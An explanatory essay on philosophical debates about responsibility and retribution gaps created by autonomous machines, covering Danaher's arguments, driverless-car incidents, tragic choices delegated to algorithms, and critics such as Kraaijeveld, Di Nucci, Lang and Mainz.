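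The third consequence is an opportunity for opponents of retributivism. Robinson's critics reply that intuitions about punishment depend on culture and can change. If robots often cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment, the public may become more willing to consider approaches aimed at reducing future harm.

The second and third predictions are in tension, because trust in the law suffers most if people's intuitions are rigid, while reformers benefit only if those intuitions are flexible. Both could still come true if people were angry at first and then adjusted. Kneer and Christen add that people could adjust too far and stop wanting to punish even those who deserve it.

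Danaher reports that many moral and legal philosophers accept retributivism, and he presents the retribution gap as a great opportunity for those who do not. He does not defend retributivism in the paper, though Kneer and Christen describe him as a retributivist who would therefore have reason to fear this opening.

### Elaine Herzberg and the attacks on driverless cars

In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the car to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

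Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so her case was not a clear retribution gap, but it may still involve scapegoating. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when a system largely outside their control fails. Whether Vasquez fits this description depends on how much of the blame belonged to Uber. She may have deserved some punishment but still have borne more than her share.

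When a car has a driver, prosecutors have someone to charge. Chen (2026), in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*, reports one such charge, after a car struck a woman in her home. But when police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they found no driver to ticket. Nobody was hurt, so we can learn little from the incident about whom people would want to punish after a death.

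Attacks on driverless cars look more like retribution. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) describes how people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked hard in front of them, in apparent retaliation for Herzberg's death. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with the accident. Kraaijeveld thinks the attacks illustrate scapegoating, although he admits that nobody can be certain of the motive.

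Attacks continued in June 2025, when people set fire to several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports the arrest of a man who allegedly attacked one in July 2026. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that endangered a passenger. According to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Denver police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since September 2026, but they are not sure they can charge him with a crime.

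None of these incidents establishes a desire for retribution. People might attack a driverless car because they are angry about traffic, surveillance or lost jobs, or because they find it funny. To show a retributive motive, we would need evidence that the attackers had a particular harm in mind and thought the car or its owner deserved to suffer for it. A rise in attacks would not be enough, because there are also more driverless cars to attack. Waymo's fleet now drives about four million miles a week.

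### Should people resist the desire to punish?

Kraaijeveld accepts that people have retributive intuitions but denies that these intuitions justify punishment. He adapts an evolutionary argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman:

1. Retributive intuitions present punishment as valuable apart from its consequences.
2. These intuitions come from emotions such as anger, which evolved because punishing people had useful consequences, such as deterring them from doing harm again.
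3. Evolution would therefore have produced the intuitions whether or not punishment had any value apart from its consequences.
4. So the intuitions are not evidence that it has such value.

The argument does not show that retributivism is false, since other reasons might support it. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn not to act on retributive intuitions when a robot does harm and nobody is to blame. He compares these intuitions to implicit biases, which people cannot simply switch off but can learn to manage. One technique is for people to rehearse a plan to think that retribution is inappropriate if they hear of harm by a robot and cannot identify anyone to blame.

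Kraaijeveld does not need the evolutionary argument for the cases Danaher describes, since retributivists already oppose punishing the innocent. Kraaijeveld accepts that the argument also applies to human crimes, where it matters more because it would remove one common reason for punishing the guilty. But the argument may also undermine our sense that suffering is bad, which evolution shaped too and which people rely on when they judge punishment by its consequences. Kraaijeveld would need to explain why that sense is more trustworthy than anger.

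The technique Danaher recommends comes from research on implicit bias, and he cites no test of it on people who are angry about a death. It also requires them to judge correctly that nobody is to blame, perhaps before any investigation is finished. The cyclist's family might reasonably suspect that the taxi company was hiding something, and their anger could help force it to explain what happened.

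## Why does Danaher think some responsibility gaps should be welcomed?

In 2022, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having, whereas Matthias, Sparrow and most of the philosophers who have tried to close such gaps treat them as bad. People often face moral choices with no fully satisfactory answer, and making these choices is a burden. A machine could make some of them without suffering, but people will feel relief only if nobody looks for a human to hold responsible afterwards. Danaher claims only that gaps are sometimes welcome, and he still thinks that taking responsibility can be a virtue.

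### Tragic choices and moral remainders

Danaher defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so whoever decides must sacrifice one of them. He gives the example of a doctor with two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. She ordinarily has a duty to save both, but she has the time and resources to save only one.

Some philosophers deny that she faces a real dilemma. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so she has no duty to save both. Another is that she should compare the consequences. If saving the 50-year-old would produce more quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the person's health), she has a duty to do so, and it cancels any duty to the other patient.

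Danaher thinks that both arguments are unconvincing to people who have to make such choices, and he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why. When two beliefs conflict, finding out the truth removes one of them. A man who thinks he married on a Friday stops believing it when he learns that the date on the certificate was a Saturday. When two desires conflict, the one we don't act on can remain. Someone who wants to spend the summer in Aruba and also in New York can choose Aruba, enjoy it, and still regret missing New York. Williams argued that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. The doctor who saves one patient still feels that she failed the other. The unmet obligation and the regret are called the moral remainder.

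The philosopher Lisa Tessman gives two reasons to expect remainders to be common. Values such as freedom and equality cannot be measured on a single scale, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in the other. People are also unique, so the doctor cannot fulfil her duty to one patient by saving another.

Both reasons are controversial, but Danaher thinks his argument can work without them. It may be enough that they seem true to people, or that people are unsure, since the doctor will then still wonder whether she chose rightly. This weaker starting point is easier to accept but supports less. Her regret shows that the choice is hard to live with, but blaming her would be unfair only if she also had no clearly better option.

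### Three ways of coping

People who face tragic choices can respond in three ways. The first is self-deception, which Danaher calls illusionism. For example, people who say they care about climate change may avoid thinking about it when they book a flight. The second is delegation, which means getting someone or something else to decide, either by weighing the reasons, as a lawyer would, or by chance, as with a coin toss. The third is responsibilisation, which means making the choice oneself and bearing the responsibility for it.

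| Way of coping | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Less distress, and less risk of being too troubled to act | Rewards ignorance, and may collapse when the conflict keeps returning |
| Delegation | Moves the burden to someone better able to bear it | Weakens people's own moral judgement, and may overload whoever decides |
| Responsibilisation | Develops moral judgement and faces the truth | Too much guilt, blame and punishment, including moral scapegoating |

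Delegation can also settle disputes. Danaher follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that authorities serve people by reasoning on their behalf. For example, two farmers may agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair, so they ask an arbitrator. The arbitrator has to decide on a specific division, because telling the farmers to divide the field fairly would not help them.

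But the people who take over a burden may suffer from it. Facebook employs thousands of moderators to review offensive and often traumatising posts so that other users do not have to see them. With responsibilisation, the danger is instead that onlookers forget the choice was tragic and punish someone for choosing differently than they would have.

### What a machine changes

Suppose a hospital's managers have to divide a budget between cancer drugs, dialysis and psychiatric care. Any division will leave some patients worse off than another would have. The managers could tell themselves that the budget is fair to everyone. They could ask an outside expert to decide, and the expert would then have to live with the result. They could decide for themselves and face the guilt and the angry relatives. Or they could leave the decision to a machine, which can take in far more data than a committee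 and, Danaher assumes, feels no distress.

If the relatives can still blame the managers for whatever the machine decides, the managers have gained little. Danaher therefore thinks the relief depends on accepting a responsibility gap. The machine cannot be responsible, and nobody should trace responsibility back to the humans. He mainly emphasizes forward-looking responsibility. Once everyone, including the managers, accepts that dividing the budget is not the managers' job, there is no reason to blame them for the result. Daniel Tigard, who denies that responsibility gaps exist, could agree that nobody can legitimately demand a culprit here, but Danaher also thinks this is a good thing.

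Danaher sets several limits on handing choices to machines. The choice must be tragic, so the managers could not use a machine to excuse buying a drug that is both worse and more expensive. They should be confident that the system is reliable and accounts for the moral trade-offs. They should also keep making enough moral choices themselves to stay in practice. If a machine could suffer from the choice, handing it over would no longer reduce the burden.

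The restriction to tragic choices excludes less than one might expect, because Danaher thinks such choices are everywhere. He counts even a donation to a deworming charity as tragic, since the donor can no longer give that money to homeless people nearby. By this standard, most public spending decisions would qualify.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof used content moderation to illustrate the trade-off in *The Argument for Not Closing Accountability Gaps* (2022), her Jotwell review of the paper. An algorithm that moderated as well as people do could spare moderators great distress. She thinks similar arguments might apply to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage. But moderators suffer largely because of what they have to look at. An algorithm could screen that material while Facebook remained fully answerable for its removals, so this benefit does not require a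 responsibility gap.

Crootof also recalls an argument against putting steering wheels in fully autonomous cars, which fits Danaher's case better. If there were a wheel, people in the car might blame themselves for a fatal crash even though no human could have reacted in time. She still expects to argue for closing gaps, but says the paper will make her arguments more nuanced.

Patients might have their own objection to the machine. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that giving high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She is concerned with roles that carry obligations to other people, such as judge and doctor, and she thinks those who hand over the decision are degraded too. If hospital managers have similar obligations, using the machine relieves them of the decision but risks degrading their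 patients.

### Lotteries, delegation and excuses

A lottery might relieve the managers just as well. Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky defend lotteries for some legal decisions when the competing claims are equally strong. If three sailors share a raft that can hold only two, they can draw lots without judging whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, and notes that computers can run very large ones. But the claims on a hospital budget are not all equal, and he thinks we would want some attempt to weigh them.

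Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for its outcome. By this argument, the managers are as responsible for a budget divided by a machine as for one they divide themselves. Danaher devised the hospital example to test the argument on a tragic choice, because most of Di Nucci's own examples are more straightforward. He gives three replies. First, a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the later choice is not, just as the farmers are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the boundary. Second, people who recognise that a choice is tragic should be slow to blame whoever delegated it. Third, it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when no machine is involved.

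The comparison with the farmers supports Danaher's argument less than it seems to. The farmers can step back because the arbitrator takes their place, and they can ask the arbitrator to explain the decision. When the managers step back, nobody replaces them. Danaher acknowledges that people who discuss delegation usually require the delegator to remain accountable, but he says he uses the word without that condition.

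Companies could abuse this freedom. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's responsibility by handing a decision to someone or something else. Their example is Facebook, which let advertisers target antisemitic categories that its algorithm had generated. The company promised to change its practices but blamed the system's complexity.

Danaher answers that if nobody should bear responsibility for a tragic choice, there is no responsibility to launder. He accepts that companies may falsely claim that a choice was tragic, so he wants open deliberation about whether it is before anyone delegates it to a machine. If the machine then causes serious unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims. The Facebook case would probably fail his test, because saving money on staff to check the categories is not a moral obligation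 that competes with keeping antisemitic advertising off the site.

### Should the machine hide its trade-offs?

Algorithms can also make tragic choices harder to ignore. Several US states used a program called COMPAS to help decide bail and parole by predicting whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that the program wrongly gave high risk scores to Black people more often than to white people. In the dispute that followed, researchers showed that a system generally cannot meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

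Suppose that a "high" score means a 60% chance of reoffending and a "low" score a 10% chance, whichever group a person belongs to. In a group of 100 people, 50 of whom will reoffend, the program must give 80 people a high score, including 32 of the 50 who will not reoffend, or 64%. In another group of 100, only 20 of whom will reoffend, it must give 20 people a high score, including 8 of the 80 who will not reoffend, or 10%. People who will not reoffend are therefore much more likely to get a high score in the first group, even though the scores mean the same thing in both. If the designers made these error rates equal, the scores would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

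A judge can make this compromise without admitting it, whereas a programmer may have to write it down. Some defenders of algorithms consider this explicitness an advantage, but it would increase the burden that Danaher wants to reduce. He replies that engineers can also build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how much weight each one gets. He thinks this opacity is sometimes desirable for tragic choices. He accepts that we lose something whichever way of coping we choose, and calls this a "meta-tragedy".

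This defence of opacity is hard to combine with open deliberation. Danaher could say that the public should debate whether to use the machine but need not see how it reaches each decision, which is much how courts treat juries. But he also wants the managers to be confident that the machine is reliable and takes the trade-offs into account. They could catch obvious mistakes, such as a budget that ignores dialysis. Beyond that, a tragic choice has no right answer to test the machine against, so they would have to examine how it weighs one group of patients against another. If they approve those weights, they have made much of the tragic choice themselves, but if they avoid looking, they are close to illusionism, which Danaher considers the least attractive response morally.

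### If nobody is to blame anyway, why use a machine?

Danaher's last reply to Di Nucci creates another problem. If it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice, then the managers should be free of blame even if they divide the budget themselves, so it is unclear what using a machine adds.

He answers that people do not behave this way. They feel guilty whatever they choose, and others blame them for it. He hopes that machines could be "the disruptive force we need to break this link". His case for machines is therefore partly a psychological prediction, and experiments so far give it mixed support. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, people who relied on a machine were treated slightly more leniently. In Kneer and Christen's, relying on a machine made the general seem more responsible. Neither experiment involved a tragic choice.

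Simpler remedies may also exist. A legislature could protect doctors from lawsuits over emergency rationing, and a hospital could offer them counselling. With either remedy, the doctors could still explain their decisions. Danaher tends to treat responsibility for a tragic choice as exposure to guilt and blame, but the relatives of a patient who died may want only an explanation and a promise to review the budget.

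Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, develop this kind of responsibility. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, so he defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues agree that this leaves a responsibility gap, but they want people to fill it voluntarily. They borrow Danaher's word and call their proposal shared responsibilisation.

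Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's advice to patients and answer for past harm. Developers would try to anticipate its errors and stop them from recurring. In the example, the radiologist would apologise, the hospital might help with the family's costs, and the developer would use the error to improve the system. Lang and colleagues argue that all of them should do this because they chose to build or use a system knowing that nobody could fully explain it. Refusing would be wrong, though not blameworthy. This obligation may be too weak to persuade a reluctant company, and they do not offer a detailed plan for making it law.

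The proposal does not directly contradict Danaher, because the radiologist's question had a right answer and his choice was not tragic. But if hospital managers could also answer for a budget without being at fault, they might escape unfair blame without leaving a responsibility gap. Danaher could object that an apology brings back some of the guilt, since in the wording Lang and colleagues suggest, the radiologist says he is sorry to have failed in his duty to the patient.

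### Is it bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing?

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) welcome some gaps without relying on tragic choices. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors, and some people would wrongly be denied aid. If officials make those errors, they are responsible for wrongdoing, which is a further harm.

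Part of that harm comes from guilt and punishment, but Mainz and colleagues follow the philosopher Victor Tadros in thinking that responsibility for wrongdoing is also bad in itself. They imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, is in hospital after a fight with another girl, Dora. One girl attacked and the other defended herself. The security footage is corrupted and neither girl remembers the fight, so nobody will ever know who started it. The parent should still hope that it was not Anna. If so, being the attacker must be bad for her even if it never leads to punishment or guilt.

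Mainz and colleagues think this explains cases that Danaher's argument cannot. Two racists in a company's personnel department reject Black applicants. One enjoys it and the other no longer cares. They face no dilemma and feel no burden, but Mainz and colleagues argue that replacing them with an AI system would make the racists' own lives go better. That may be true, but the unfair treatment of applicants is a much stronger reason for the company to replace them. The argument is also less convincing for a careful official who is misled into an honest mistake, because it is doubtful that the official is responsible for wrongdoing in the way Anna would be.

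A machine would also deprive the officials of credit for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply that doing wrong may matter more than doing right, and that even if the two matter equally, people may do wrong more often. Suppose each right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and each wrong one −10. Officials who are right 40% of the time average (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 per decision. With a machine the average is 0, because nobody is responsible.

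But officials who are right 90% of the time average +8, and with equal weights, any official who is right more than half the time has a positive average. If a wrong decision is nine times as bad as a right one is good, officials must be right more than 90% of the time for their average to be positive. The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad wrong decisions are compared with how good right ones are. Mainz and colleagues claim only that sparing people responsibility is one reason to automate, and that other reasons may outweigh it. For example, doctors could reasonably resent losing their jobs, even if the aim was to spare them responsibility.

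### How the argument fits with Danaher's other work

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) had already written about lost credit in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. They argue that achievement helps make work meaningful and that automation threatens achievement. The size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, the person's contribution to it, the effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation mainly reduces the first three. If an algorithm designs an efficient car and people only assemble it, they can take little credit for the design. Danaher and Nyholm describe this achievement gap as the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap.

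The comparison is inexact because people may go on wanting someone to blame after an accident, but may stop thinking that anyone deserves praise for a car's design once they learn that an algorithm produced it. The workers have still lost a chance to achieve something, whether or not we call this a gap. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes a weak claim, that automation may produce achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. The weak claim is easier to defend because new kinds of work might make up for what automation takes away.

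This loss is also a reason against delegating tragic choices to machines. Managers who divide a hospital budget wisely and humanely achieve something difficult. If a machine decides for them, they avoid the guilt but lose the achievement. Danaher partly addresses this loss when he warns about losing moral practice.

The 2022 paper also returns to Danaher's 2016 suggestion that retribution gaps might give opponents of retributivism an opportunity. He draws on philosophers who doubt free will and think that blame and punishment are often unjust, though he does not accept everything they say. He suggests relying more on social insurance and less on individual liability. In 2016 he mainly predicted the consequences of a gap, but he now recommends leaving some gaps open.

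Danaher's 2016 paper makes this recommendation harder to carry out. If retributive attitudes are as stubborn as that paper's argument requires, the relatives of patients who lose out under the machine's budget may still blame the managers, so the managers may get little relief from using the machine. For the recommendation to work, people's attitudes to blame must change, at least for tragic choices. Danaher discusses how technology can unsettle moral norms more generally in *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI.
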